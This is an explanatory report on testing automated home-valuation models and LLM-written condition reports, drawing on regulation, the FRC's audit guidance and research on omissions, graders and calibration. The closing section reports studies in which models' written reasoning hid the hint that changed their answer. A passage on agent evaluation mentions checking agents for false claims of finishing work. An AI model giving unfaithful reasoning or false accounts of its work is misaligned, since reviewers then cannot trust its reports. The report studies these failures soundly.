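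The agencies replied that lenders can get help from vendors and other third parties but remain responsible for compliance. Several commenters had asked for one independent body to test AVMs and another to set standards. The agencies agreed that such bodies could be useful but did not create them. Shared testing would solve much of the problem, since one test on 4,000 sales could serve a hundred small banks, but a bank that lends mostly in one remote valley would still need to know how the model performs there.

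Some lenders wanted the duty to fall on the vendors, who decide how to build the models. The agencies answered that the statute applies to originators and issuers. The rule therefore affects vendors mainly through their customers' demands. One commenter doubted that credit unions had the bargaining power to examine a vendor's algorithm.

The nondiscrimination standard attracted more opposition. Critics said that the law already prohibited discrimination, that documented cases of biased AVMs were uncommon, and that the cost of compliance could push community banks back to appraisals. Supporters feared that models trained on past prices would reproduce past discrimination. The agencies kept the standard, partly because a single biased model can do widespread harm when it values many homes.

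When commenters asked for more detail, the agencies often referred them to existing guidance. In April 2026 the main bank regulators withdrew part of it, their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of those regulators, the replacement sets no enforceable standards and is most relevant to banks with assets above $30 billion. It also excludes generative and agentic AI. Small lenders can still use the consumer finance regulator's October 2024 compliance guide, available on the CFPB's *Quality control standards for automated valuation models* page. The AVM rule remains binding, but there is less official help with testing than the agencies assumed when they answered commenters.

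Lenders may also start using AVMs for more loans. The Federal Register's *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (2026), an executive order from March, told regulators to consider expanding the use of AI valuation tools. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations give recommendations for improving home appraisal regulations* (2026) reports that in August three associations asked regulators to exempt homes below $625,000 from appraisal, up from $400,000. The associations also wanted banks to be free to use automated tools as the main check on a property's value without a regulator's prior approval.

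### Three measures of error

Suppose an AVM values five houses, and its estimates are 12% too low, 3% too low, 1% too high, 5% too high and 20% too high. The *median absolute error* is the middle error by size, regardless of direction. In order, the sizes are 1%, 3%, 5%, 12% and 20%, so the median is 5%. The *share within 10%*, which vendors call PE10 or PPE10, is three out of five, or 60%.

Neither measure shows how bad the worst errors are. If the estimate that was 20% too high had been 90% too high, both results would be the same. The measures also hide the direction of the errors. A model that overvalued every house by exactly 5% would have the same median absolute error, and all its estimates would be within 10%, but a lender using it would overestimate the value of the house securing every loan. Lenders should therefore also check whether each estimate is too high or too low.

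The *forecast standard deviation* comes with the estimate, before the sale price is known. It predicts how widely the errors will spread for similar homes, as a percentage of the estimate. According to the *Technical Summary* of a British automated valuation model (AVM), the developer takes this figure from a table that sorts homes by confidence score, property type and price band. A flat with an unusual history might get 15%, and an ordinary semi-detached house 8%.

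### Is the stated confidence right?

Suppose the AVM values the three-bedroom house at 300,000 with a forecast standard deviation of 8%. If the model is right on average and its errors are normally distributed, about 68% of them should be no larger than one standard deviation. For this house, 8% is 24,000, so the range is 276,000 to 324,000. The house sold for 285,000, which is inside the range.

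To test the model's confidence, a lender can collect 400 comparable sales for which the AVM also gave a deviation of 8%, and count how many prices fell within 8% of their estimates. It should find about 272. Suppose it finds 232, or 58%. If the errors are independent, chance would usually move the count by only about 9 in either direction:

√(400 × 0.68 × 0.32) ≈ 9.3

The shortfall of 40 is more than four times as large, so bad luck is not a believable explanation. The tool is overconfident.

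If the errors are normally distributed, a 58% hit rate implies a true deviation of about 10%, which would widen the range for this house to about 270,000 to 330,000. If a bank lends 270,000 against the house, the chance that the house would sell for less than the loan is about 11% on the model's figures and about 16% with the wider deviation.

Before widening the ranges, the lender should look at the 168 sales that fell outside them. If about half sold above the range and half below, the model is probably right on average but its ranges are too narrow. If 140 sold below the range, the model overvalues houses, and the vendor needs to lower the estimates.

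Real errors may not follow the normal distribution. Even if 68% of prices fall within one standard deviation of their estimates, too many of the rest can be very far off, so the lender should also check that about 380 of the 400 prices fall within two standard deviations, or 16%. Ranges can also be too wide. If 340 prices fell within 8% of their estimates, the model would be underconfident, and the lender might be paying for inspections it did not need.

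As with likelihood ratios, this test requires only the stated confidence and the true answers, so customers can check a model that the vendor keeps secret.

### Published accuracy results

In May 2026 the American data company ATTOM (2026) announced a new automated valuation model (AVM). The company reported a median absolute error of 2.9%, with more than 80% of valuations within 10% of the sale price. The results came from repeated tests on a decade of home sales, using sales that the model had not been trained on.

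The British developer tested its AVM on 147,239 sales in the second quarter of 2026. Taken together, its results put about 57% of valuations within 10% of the price. But the *Technical Summary* also breaks them down by price:

| Price band | Median absolute error | Share within 10% | Sales tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under £150,000 | 14.2% | 38% | 22,813 |
| £150,000 to £300,000 | 8.1% | 59% | 59,923 |
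| £300,000 to £500,000 | 7.1% | 64% | 42,371 |
| £500,000 to £1 million | 8.2% | 58% | 19,717 |
| Over £1 million | 12.5% | 41% | 2,415 |

A lender that knew only the overall 57% would expect too much of the model for cheap homes. Part of the gap may come from how the developer grouped the homes. If it was by sale price, the cheapest band would include some ordinary houses that happened to sell for very little, and the model would look worse there than it is. Property type made less difference, with a median error of 9.9% for flats and 7.9% for detached houses.

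ATTOM's better figures do not prove that its model is better, because the two tests used different homes in different countries and each developer tested its own product. To compare the models fairly, someone would have to run both on the same sales, with the same information about each home.

The Welsh results are harder to compare with either because Tesseract Academy reports a mean absolute error, which is £69,646 for the model that combines several formulas. A few very large errors can raise a mean a lot without changing the median. Tesseract Academy also measured the share of price variation that the model explained within each of nine small areas. The average was 26.1%, but the share ranged from 1.7% in one area, where the model could hardly distinguish more expensive homes from cheaper ones, to 51.5% in another.

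### Prices the model already knows

Testing a model on the sales it was trained on does not show how well it values other houses, because it could score perfectly by storing every recorded price. Testers therefore use hold-out data, which are sales left out of training, as ATTOM did.

An AVM that uses asking prices may do very well in a test on recent sales, because homes often sell for close to the advertised price. But when an owner wants to refinance a mortgage, the home is usually not on the market, so the model lacks its most useful input. One commenter on the American rule asked the agencies for guidance on the use of pricing information in AVMs. ATTOM does not say in its announcement whether its model had asking prices.

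A lender can avoid both problems by getting the estimates before the homes are advertised. It could have the vendor value 5,000 unadvertised homes on 1 January and store the figures where the vendor cannot change them. By the end of June, perhaps 100 of the homes will have sold. The lender can then compare their sale prices with the stored estimates, after allowing for any general rise or fall in the market. This takes longer than a test on old sales and needs many more valuations, but the sale prices cannot have influenced the estimates.

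### Homes that seldom sell

Areas where few homes are sold provide the least data for building AVMs and the fewest prices for testing them. In a valley with six sales a year, a model could be wrong by 20% without anyone collecting enough evidence to be sure. ATTOM says that models based on recent comparable sales lose accuracy when the market is slow, and that its own model compensates by using more than 30 years of past sales, adjusted for time. This is a reasonable approach, but a sale from 1998 is poor evidence of what buyers now pay to live near a new railway station.

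Even in a busy market, a test against sale prices leaves out the homes that did not sell. Those homes may differ from the ones that sold in ways that the model's data do not capture. Owners often repair and paint a house before selling it, while a borrower who has fallen behind on the mortgage may have put off repairing the roof. The American rule applies when a lender uses an AVM to decide whether to change such a borrower's loan, but there will be no sale price to check the figure against.

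The vendor Clear Capital (2026) acknowledges that its AVM assumed homes were in average condition, which made it more likely to overvalue those in poor condition and undervalue those with major improvements. A lender can look for such errors by sending appraisers to randomly selected unsold homes. The appraisers may also be wrong, so a 5% difference on one house means little. But if the AVM's valuation were higher than the appraiser's on 80 houses out of 100, the lender would have good reason to investigate.

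### Errors that fall on particular groups

An AVM can be accurate on average and still perform worse for some groups. In the United States, researchers have mostly compared neighbourhoods by race. *Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (Neal, Zhu and Young, 2021) found larger percentage errors in majority-Black neighbourhoods than in majority-white ones, and attributed the difference to consistently lower sale prices. An error of 15,000 is 5% of a 300,000 price but 10% of a 150,000 price.

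In a later paper, *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models*, Zhu, Neal and Young added data on the condition of the homes and used more advanced machine learning. They found that both helped to measure the size and causes of the errors more accurately. They also warned that an AVM can produce racial disparities even without information about the race of the buyer or the neighbourhood.

The vendor Veros reached a different conclusion about its own AVM. *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*, in National Mortgage News, reports that Veros found differences of at most 0.01 percentage points for areas with mainly Black, Hispanic or Asian households. The gap was as much as 5 percentage points in the study by the Urban Institute, the research organisation where Neal and Zhu work. One Veros study covered Chicago, Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Philadelphia, according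 to National Mortgage Professional's *Veros Says It Study Shows AVM Eliminates Racial Bias*.

Both findings could be right, because the researchers studied different models and places. Veros also took account of differences in the housing, such as its age and number of rooms, which helps to separate the effect of race from that of old houses. But if a model makes larger errors on old houses, and Black families in a city mostly live in them, those families still get the larger errors. Veros has a commercial interest in the result, so an independent test of its model would be more persuasive.

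A model can also make larger errors in one neighbourhood than in another without undervaluing its homes on average. Suppose half the valuations in one neighbourhood are 10% too high and half are 10% too low, while every valuation in another is 5% too low. The first neighbourhood has the larger absolute error, but the model undervalues homes on average only in the second. A lender that wants to meet the nondiscrimination standard should measure both absolute error and average undervaluation, and it needs enough sales in each neighbourhood to tell a real difference from chance.

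### Models that change after the test

Test results apply to the version tested. On 7 October 2026, Clear Capital announced that its AVM would begin using information from photographs about the condition and quality of homes. Existing customers would receive the new version automatically from the next day, without having to change their own systems. A lender that had tested the AVM in September would then have results for a model it no longer used.

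The change was probably an improvement. In Clear Capital's tests, it raised the share of valuations within 10% of market value by 3.81%. The company's announcement does not give the original share or make clear whether the increase is in percentage points. If the old share was 80%, the new one could be 83.8% or about 83%. A higher overall share also does not guarantee better results for every group of homes. Photographs might help most with recently advertised homes and do little for a house that last sold in 1995.

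A lender can ask the vendor for advance notice of such changes. It can also have every new version value the same set of homes, whose sale prices it knows, much as an audit firm uses its test ledger. If the valuations of terraced houses in one town jump by 6% between versions, the lender can check those first. But the vendor may later train its model on the sales of these homes, so the lender also needs new sales to test with.

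## How is a tool that returns open-ended text checked?

The LLM's condition report on the three-bedroom house might contain 30 claims about the roof, walls, drains and windows. None of them can be checked against a sale price, as an AVM's figure may be. Another competent surveyor would write a different but equally good report, and the LLM may also write a different one if it is run again on the same notes.

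Small chances of error add up over a long report. If each of the 30 claims is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole report is free of error is:

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

About one report in four therefore contains at least one wrong statement. For 95% of reports to be free of error, each claim would need about a 99.8% chance of being correct. A vendor who quotes accuracy per claim can make a tool sound much more reliable than it is for a client who cares about whole reports.

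In practice the errors are often connected. If the LLM receives photographs of the wrong house, most of its claims may be wrong. In the extreme case, one report in a hundred is wrong throughout and the other 99 are perfect, although the reliability of each claim is still 99%. A firm should therefore count both the wrong claims and the reports that contain them. It also has to weigh the wrong claims by their consequences, because a mistake about the colour of the front door costs the buyer nothing and a mistake about the walls may cost 40,000.

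### The FRC's list of what can go wrong

In March 2026 the FRC published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which it describes as the first on the subject from any audit regulator. An agentic tool, or agent, pursues a goal over several steps and may have some freedom to decide how. The FRC's announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), presents the guidance as a statement of good practice, not a response to poor audits. The guidance is for the central teams that build and approve tools at audit firms, but most of it would apply equally well to a surveying firm.

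The FRC separates three kinds of risk to an audit. First, the tool's output may be deficient. Second, an auditor may misuse sound output, for example by treating a summary of any leases in a set of contracts as a summary of the contracts. Third, the firm's method may fall short of auditing standards even though the tool works and staff follow their instructions. For example, a tool that examines every contract may give weaker evidence about each one than an auditor who tests a few thoroughly, and a firm could wrongly treat the two as equal.

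The FRC lists five ways in which an LLM's output can be deficient. In the house report they might look like this:

- Hallucination: the report mentions a new boiler that appears nowhere in the surveyor's notes or photographs.
- Omission: the notes record a cracked lintel, and the report does not mention it.
- Distortion: the notes call the damp in the back bedroom slight, and the report calls it extensive.
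- Faulty reasoning: the report concludes from a photograph of the front slope that the whole roof is sound.
- Inconsistency: one paragraph describes the damp, and the summary calls every room dry.

A surveyor can look for most of these by comparing each sentence with the notes and the rest of the report, but has to look for omissions in a different way.

### Finding what is missing

Checking a report sentence by sentence cannot reveal a missing defect, because there is no sentence about it to check. If the notes record eight defects and the report correctly describes six, every claim passes and the report scores 100%, as it would if it described only one. Checking whether each defect in the notes appears in the report gives a score of six out of eight, or 75%. If the notes also omit a defect, such as a cracked lintel, this comparison misses it too, and someone has to inspect the house again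 to find it.

A checker who searches from the source must also judge which facts belonged in the report, because the notes may contain hundreds and a report that included them all would be too long to be useful.

Much of the evidence on omissions comes from medicine. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, analysed physicians' comments on 147 AI summaries of patients' records. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations or errors only five times. The tool used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 that could process only a few notes at once, so the counts are a poor guide to today's models.

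Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, tried to automate the search for omissions. They trained a model to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would include in a summary, using doctors' own summaries from thousands of hospital admissions. For each new summary, the system picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong and has an LLM check whether the summary covers them. Two clinicians then reviewed the ten strongest candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions. The true number per summary could be higher, because the clinicians saw only ten candidates, or lower, if an omission should count only when both clinicians would confirm it.

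People also leave things out. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters preferred the AI's summary to the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it left out fewer important details. A firm judging whether an LLM's omissions are acceptable should therefore also count the omissions in its surveyors' own reports.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test for omissions by altering the source. In the house example, a tester would change "cracked lintel" to "sound lintel" in the notes, leave the report alone, and use a model to calculate how probable the report's wording is given the altered notes. The probability should fall sharply if the report mentions the crack and hardly change if it ignores the lintel. This can confirm an omission, but only if somebody has already chosen to test the lintel.

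Asking another LLM to look for gaps may not help much. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models by having them review lists of acceptable answers that contained planted errors. The models detected wrongly added answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. Allowing for false alarms, their detection of missing answers was not clearly distinguishable from chance. The study used mostly open models and a simple form of review, so stronger models with more time may do better.

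### Certifying a tool for one use

The FRC advises firms to certify a tool for a stated use. An LLM certified for summarising board minutes still needs a separate certification before anyone uses it on leases. The firm decides how broadly to define each use. A broader definition means fewer certifications but more work on each.

Certification can cover the tool's inputs, design and outputs. Firms usually cannot see an LLM's training data or how bought-in components work, so certification may rely more on the outputs than it would for other software. The FRC suggests testing ordinary cases, unusual cases and cases aimed at known weaknesses such as overconfidence. It also suggests testing a diverse range of cases, because it is hard to predict where an opaque tool will fail. A firm may need to recertify the tool after an important update, a change of use or repeated problems.

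The FRC gives no sample size or maximum error rate. It expects tests of LLM output to be mostly qualitative, and leaves it to professional judgement how many deficiencies to tolerate, and how serious. That is reasonable for text, where one very bad sentence can matter more than ten clumsy ones. But a firm that has spent a year building a tool will be tempted to accept whatever errors the tests find. It can guard against this by setting minimum acceptable results before testing begins, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes and the Forensic Science Regulator already requires of laboratories.

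A firm that judges each report qualitatively still has to draw conclusions from a sample. Suppose it picks 60 reports at random and a surveyor finds no serious error in any of them. If the true share of reports with a serious error is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The surveyor found no serious errors in the 60 reports, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be nearly 5%. For a firm that produces 4,000 reports a year, that is almost 200 seriously wrong reports. When a sample contains no serious errors, the upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of reports checked, so a firm needs about 300 clean reports to bring it down to 1%. If the surveyor had found one serious error among the 60, the limit would be nearly 8%.

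The calculation assumes that the surveyor catches every error. A surveyor who catches only half could get a clean sample from a tool with an error rate of nearly 10%. If the surveyor reads the reports without the notes, the sample puts no upper limit on the rate of omissions. RICS does not set a size for dip samples, and a firm that checks only ten reports a quarter will learn very little from any one quarter.

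Before fully certifying a tool, a firm may release it to a few teams. According to the FRC, these teams often carry out the usual procedure in full alongside the AI one. This saves no time, but it probably gives the firm the best evidence it can get of what the tool omits, because someone has done the work without relying on the tool's output.

Small firms will struggle with much of this. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics, points out that they lack the specialist teams the FRC has in mind and depend heavily on outside suppliers. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology board, wanted more on working with vendors, since most AI in audit comes as a feature of an existing product.

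### Trading testing against reading

The FRC treats testing and human review as partly interchangeable. A lighter review may be enough if a tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it. If auditors write their own prompts, central tests are a weaker guide to the outputs they will get, so the review may need to be more thorough. The FRC also accepts a higher risk of deficient output if an AI procedure would still be less likely than the alternatives to miss a misstatement.

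In its first example, an imaginary firm builds a tool to summarise a company's board minutes and point the auditor to the most relevant parts. Software divides the minutes into numbered passages so the LLM can cite its source for every statement. The LLM summarises each meeting separately, looks across all the minutes for themes that no single meeting would reveal, and then combines the results. Prompts written in advance instruct it to include anything whose relevance is doubtful. The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, and rewrites the prompts when it finds faults.

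The imaginary firm does not demand perfect accuracy, because the auditor must also read the minutes. Without that reading, it would have tolerated fewer errors in the tests. In this procedure, the reading is the main protection against omissions from the summary. The FRC presents the tool as a way to focus the auditor's reading and perhaps catch something the auditor would have missed. The firm considers a more complex tool that might make the reading unnecessary, but doubts that current models would be consistent enough.

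It is practical for a firm to read all of one company's minutes, but not a thousand leases. For the leases, the firm has to rely more on testing, and sample size matters much more.

Agents raise a further difficulty because each step builds on earlier ones. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a linked set of physics problems, and one agent made an early sign error that it carried through the set. The FRC recommends control points, where a person checks an intermediate result, authorises an action or chooses the next step. For example, an agent might read leases, calculate what a company owes and email the landlords for confirmation. A control point after the reading stage can stop a misread rent from entering the calculation. Another belongs just before the agent sends the emails, since nobody can take them back.

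### Rubrics and wrong answer keys

A rubric is a list of things a good answer should contain or avoid. One item for the house report might be "mentions every defect marked serious in the notes". A rubric breaks one large, vague judgement into smaller ones that different people can make in the same way. It can also catch omissions, but only those its writer anticipated.

Rubrics work badly if they reject good answers that their writer did not foresee. Chen and colleagues had LLMs write tests for computer programs and found that the tests accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, because the models had invented requirements that were not in the task. Giving the models time to reason solved a similar problem where a simple rule defined the right answers, but did not reliably fix the program tests. Discarding any set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct reduced wrongful rejections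 to 5% or less, but also eliminated most of the sets. A firm can similarly test its rubric on a few reports that experienced surveyors consider excellent.

Experts make mistakes in answer keys too. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics and initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and the agent's answer matched the corrected solution in every such case. The agent's final score, with web access, was 49 out of 50.

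Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) dealt with a faulty answer key on a larger scale in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of 50 airline customer-service tasks in a popular test, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The agents then looked noticeably better calibrated, as one would expect if the faulty key had been marking confident, correct answers as wrong.

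When a tool and an expert disagree, a firm should therefore recheck both. It should also have someone recheck a random selection of the cases where they agreed, because rechecking only the disagreements favours the tool. If the LLM and the surveyor both overlook the lintel, for example, a check of the disagreements will miss the error.

### Running the same task again

Several recent studies repeated identical tasks to see how much the results varied. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents on 108 professional tasks, five times each. Depending on the agent, the result changed between pass, partial pass and fail on 18% to 46% of tasks. The researchers also checked whether rerunning the grading confirmed the recorded passes, whether the agent had worked out its answer, and whether it had made false statements about finishing the job. Of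 84 passes, 19 met all these checks and were also stable across runs. This standard is strict because the researchers also rejected a pass if they could not rerun the grading.

A steady average can hide this kind of variation. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range coding model five times. Its overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.9. But of 32 test points, it passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. The average may be good enough for choosing between tools, but a client receives the result of one run. An agent with an 80% chance of getting a particular task right has a 33% chance of doing so five times in a row.

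Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also affect the results. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models with paraphrased instructions and deliberate technical faults. Most models coped well with the faults, but many were sensitive to the paraphrases. Consistency across identical runs had improved little over two years of model releases, although the study covered only two sets of tasks. The sensitivity to paraphrasing supports the imaginary audit firm's decision to make auditors use tested prompts, though this makes the tool less adaptable.

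Variation between outputs can also show what to check. If a surveyor has the LLM write the house report three times and only two versions mention the lintel, the surveyor knows to inspect it. Three identical statements that the roof is sound are less reassuring than they seem, because all three may rest on the same photograph of the front slope.

### LLMs as graders

Paying people to grade thousands of reports is expensive, so developers often use another LLM. They usually justify this by reporting how often it agrees with human graders, and that figure can mislead. Suppose a surveyor and an LLM each pass 80% of reports. Even if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

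kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 85% of reports, kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM graders using about 541,000 judgements. On people's preferences between chatbot answers, a grader that agreed with people 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. On questions with objectively correct answers, the best two graders reached kappas of 0.84 and 0.88. LLM graders are therefore much better suited to checking whether a report has the right number of bedrooms than to checking whether its advice is sensible. Two graders gave highly repeatable verdicts but clearly favoured answers because of the order in which they appeared, so repeatability alone does not prove accuracy.

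Results in law fall between these extremes. In *LexRubric* (2026), an LLM grader agreed with legal experts on 79% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.59. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of legal reasoning in German law, the LLM's average mark was almost the same as the human reviewers'. But it agreed with them less on whether an answer's result was correct when the answer was written by an LLM (a correlation of 0.62) than when it was written by a person (0.76), and firms mostly want to grade text written by LLMs.

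Some favourable results come from showing reviewers an LLM's grade and asking whether it is reasonable. This is an easier test than having them grade the work independently and comparing the results, because people may accept a plausible grade that they would not have given themselves. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people reviewed an LLM's grades for research reports after seeing each grade and its justification, and 97.5% of their individual verdicts were that the grade was reasonable. LLM graders also tend to favour their own writing, according to research summarised in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), so a firm should avoid having the same model write and grade a report.

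Human disagreement limits what any grader can achieve. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), people agreed less with each other on open-ended tasks, and the LLM also agreed less with them. Before buying a grader, a firm could have two surveyors mark the same 50 reports separately. If the surveyors often disagree, the firm should rewrite the rubric first.

### Is an LLM's stated confidence calibrated?

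An LLM will state its confidence in an answer as a percentage if asked. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The average stated confidence was 88%, but only 79% of the answers were right. The models were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they stated a 34% chance of being right, but the true chance was under 10%.

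Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, so lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average. The best two models scored 0.103, close to the one human tester's 0.105, but five of the 15 did worse than guessing this way. The score depends on both accuracy and calibration, so a poor score alone doesn't show which one a model lacks.

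Even when an LLM is well calibrated, a surveyor may not be able to tell which of its claims to check. An LLM that gives every sentence a 90% chance of being correct, and is right about 90% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its percentages don't distinguish the correct sentences from the incorrect ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but the ability to tell successes from failures had improved on only one of two sets of tasks.

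A single confidence figure for a long text, such as 85% for a whole report, blends sure statements with doubtful ones. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) favours a figure for each claim, so that a reader can accept some claims and investigate others. Separate figures are harder to calibrate, however. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), special training cut the calibration error for individual sentences by about 40%, but confidence in whole reports was still better calibrated.

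*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) describes the usual calibration methods as largely infeasible for long, open-domain reports, because there are no definitive answers to compare them with. That is too pessimistic for a report on a house, because someone can inspect the walls. A firm could test the LLM's confidence as a lender tests an AVM's, by sending surveyors to check 200 claims that the LLM rated 90% likely and counting how many were right. The obstacle is the cost of the visits. Calibration tests also can't reveal a defect that the LLM left out, because it has no percentage attached to it.

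### How different are the two kinds of tool?

| | AVM | LLM condition report |
|---|---|---|
| What there is to check | One figure | Many claims, and whatever is missing |
| Standard of comparison | A sale price, if the house sells | The notes, another surveyor or a fresh inspection |
| Effect of missing a failing roof | A larger error when the house sells | No wrong sentence to find |
| Cost of one more test case | Very little, once sales data exist | Part of a surveyor's working day |
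| Same input again | Usually the same figure | Often different wording, sometimes different content |
| Stated confidence | Testable on thousands of sales | Testable claim by claim, at a cost |

Most of these differences are of degree. Many houses do not sell for decades, so an AVM's figure for them goes untested too. A condition report can sometimes be checked against later events, such as a roof leaking or a builder opening up a wall. This evidence comes slowly and is uneven, since a dry year does not prove that the roof was sound. But a firm that recorded its clients' repairs and complaints would gradually build up a track record.

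Developers can also turn text into numbers. Chandra and colleagues asked for numerical answers instead of formulas, partly to avoid the errors an LLM grader might make. In the FRC's second example, an LLM searches a company's contracts for signs that it may have recorded revenue wrongly, such as refunds or contingent payments. A calculator combines the signs into a risk score, and the auditor tests every contract above a threshold. Nobody reviews each score, so the firm relies heavily on its earlier tests.

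Auditors can test such a tool much as a lender tests an automated valuation model (AVM). Suppose 900 of 1,000 contracts score below the threshold. Auditors read a random sample of 100 of those and find three that the tool should have flagged, which suggests that it missed about 27 of the 900. The estimate is rough, but it covers omissions because the auditors read the contracts themselves.

The score is only as good as the list of signs it is based on, and much of a condition report does not suit scoring. A firm can still test different parts of the report in different ways. It can check the number of bedrooms against a floor plan and the damp with a meter. To check the advice on whether the damp should worry a buyer, it needs a second surveyor, who may reasonably disagree with the first.

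## Do explanations, records and human review catch wrong outputs?

Professional standards depend on practitioners noticing when a tool is wrong, on the assumption that an explanation, a careful reading and a written record will help. Researchers have run many experiments on explanations and human review, mostly with doctors and sometimes with auditors or estate agents, but they have hardly tested records.

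### What SHAP and LIME can hide

SHAP and LIME, the methods the FRC mentions, explain an output by changing the inputs and measuring how the result changes. Their weaknesses are easiest to see in a simple model of house values. The model starts from a base of 80,000 and adds 2,000 for each square metre and 20,000 for a garage, so it values a house of 100 square metres with a garage at 300,000.

SHAP measures each feature's contribution against an average, and somebody has to choose which houses go into that average. The houses in the whole town might average 85 square metres, with garages at half of them. Those in the same street might average 110 square metres, all with garages. For this model, each contribution is the amount by which the house differs from the average, multiplied by the model's rate for that feature:

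| | Compared with the town | Compared with the street |
|---|---|---|
| Average valuation | 260,000 | 320,000 |
| Contribution of floor area | +30,000 | −20,000 |
| Contribution of garage | +10,000 | 0 |
| Valuation of this house | 300,000 | 300,000 |

Both explanations are correct, but a surveyor could easily misread either. The model adds 20,000 for a garage, and neither column contains that figure.

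LIME fits its formula to variations on the house, and somebody has to choose how far to vary the details. Suppose the model adds 2,000 for each square metre up to 110 and 1,000 for each one above that. Floor areas between 95 and 105 then give a rate of 2,000 per square metre. Areas of 80, 100 and 120 give valuations of 260,000, 300,000 and 330,000, and the best straight line through them rises by 1,750 per square metre, a rate the model doesn't use anywhere. A surveyor who sees only the finished explanation cannot tell which range the vendor chose.

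Both methods can also produce impossible houses, such as one with five bedrooms in 40 square metres. The training data contained no such houses, so the model's valuations of them are close to arbitrary, yet those valuations can affect the explanation for an ordinary house.

A good explanation can still expose a wrong input. If it adds value for a garage that the house doesn't have, the surveyor has found an error. But no explanation of this kind can reveal a fact that is missing from the model's inputs. If the AVM has no information about the failing roof, the contributions will add up to 300,000 whether the house is worth 300,000 or 260,000.

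### How property experts respond to explanations

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) studied how LIME explanations affect the way people process information. In an experiment described in a later version of the paper, property experts estimated listing prices for real German apartments. Some worked alone, some saw a model's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanations changed how participants made sense of the information. This helps if the model has captured a real pattern in the market, but an expert could also adopt the model's mistakes and repeat them on the next apartment.

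In another experiment, *Please Take Over*, estate agents were more willing to hand apartment valuations to an AI system when its workings were explainable, although the standards rely on explanations to help practitioners question outputs. Handing over the valuations may still be sensible if the system values apartments better than the agents do.

### Does an LLM's reasoning show where its answer came from?

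Many LLMs write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. The FRC's 2026 guidance on generative AI suggests showing this reasoning to users. This helps a reviewer most if the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning it reflects what produced the answer.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it discloses what influenced the answer. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, the hint had probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning would mention it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so length is not a reliable sign of candour.

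Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions with and without six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. An LLM grader found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Larger models were not clearly more likely to acknowledge the hint.

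The rate at which hints were acknowledged in the reasoning also varied by type of hint. It was 79.4% for a supposedly stolen answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before. The result for the professor's opinion is a concern for auditors because their prompts may contain similar opinions. If a prompt mentions that the finance director thinks a lease ends in 2031, the LLM may adopt that date and then discuss the lease's clauses at length without mentioning the director.

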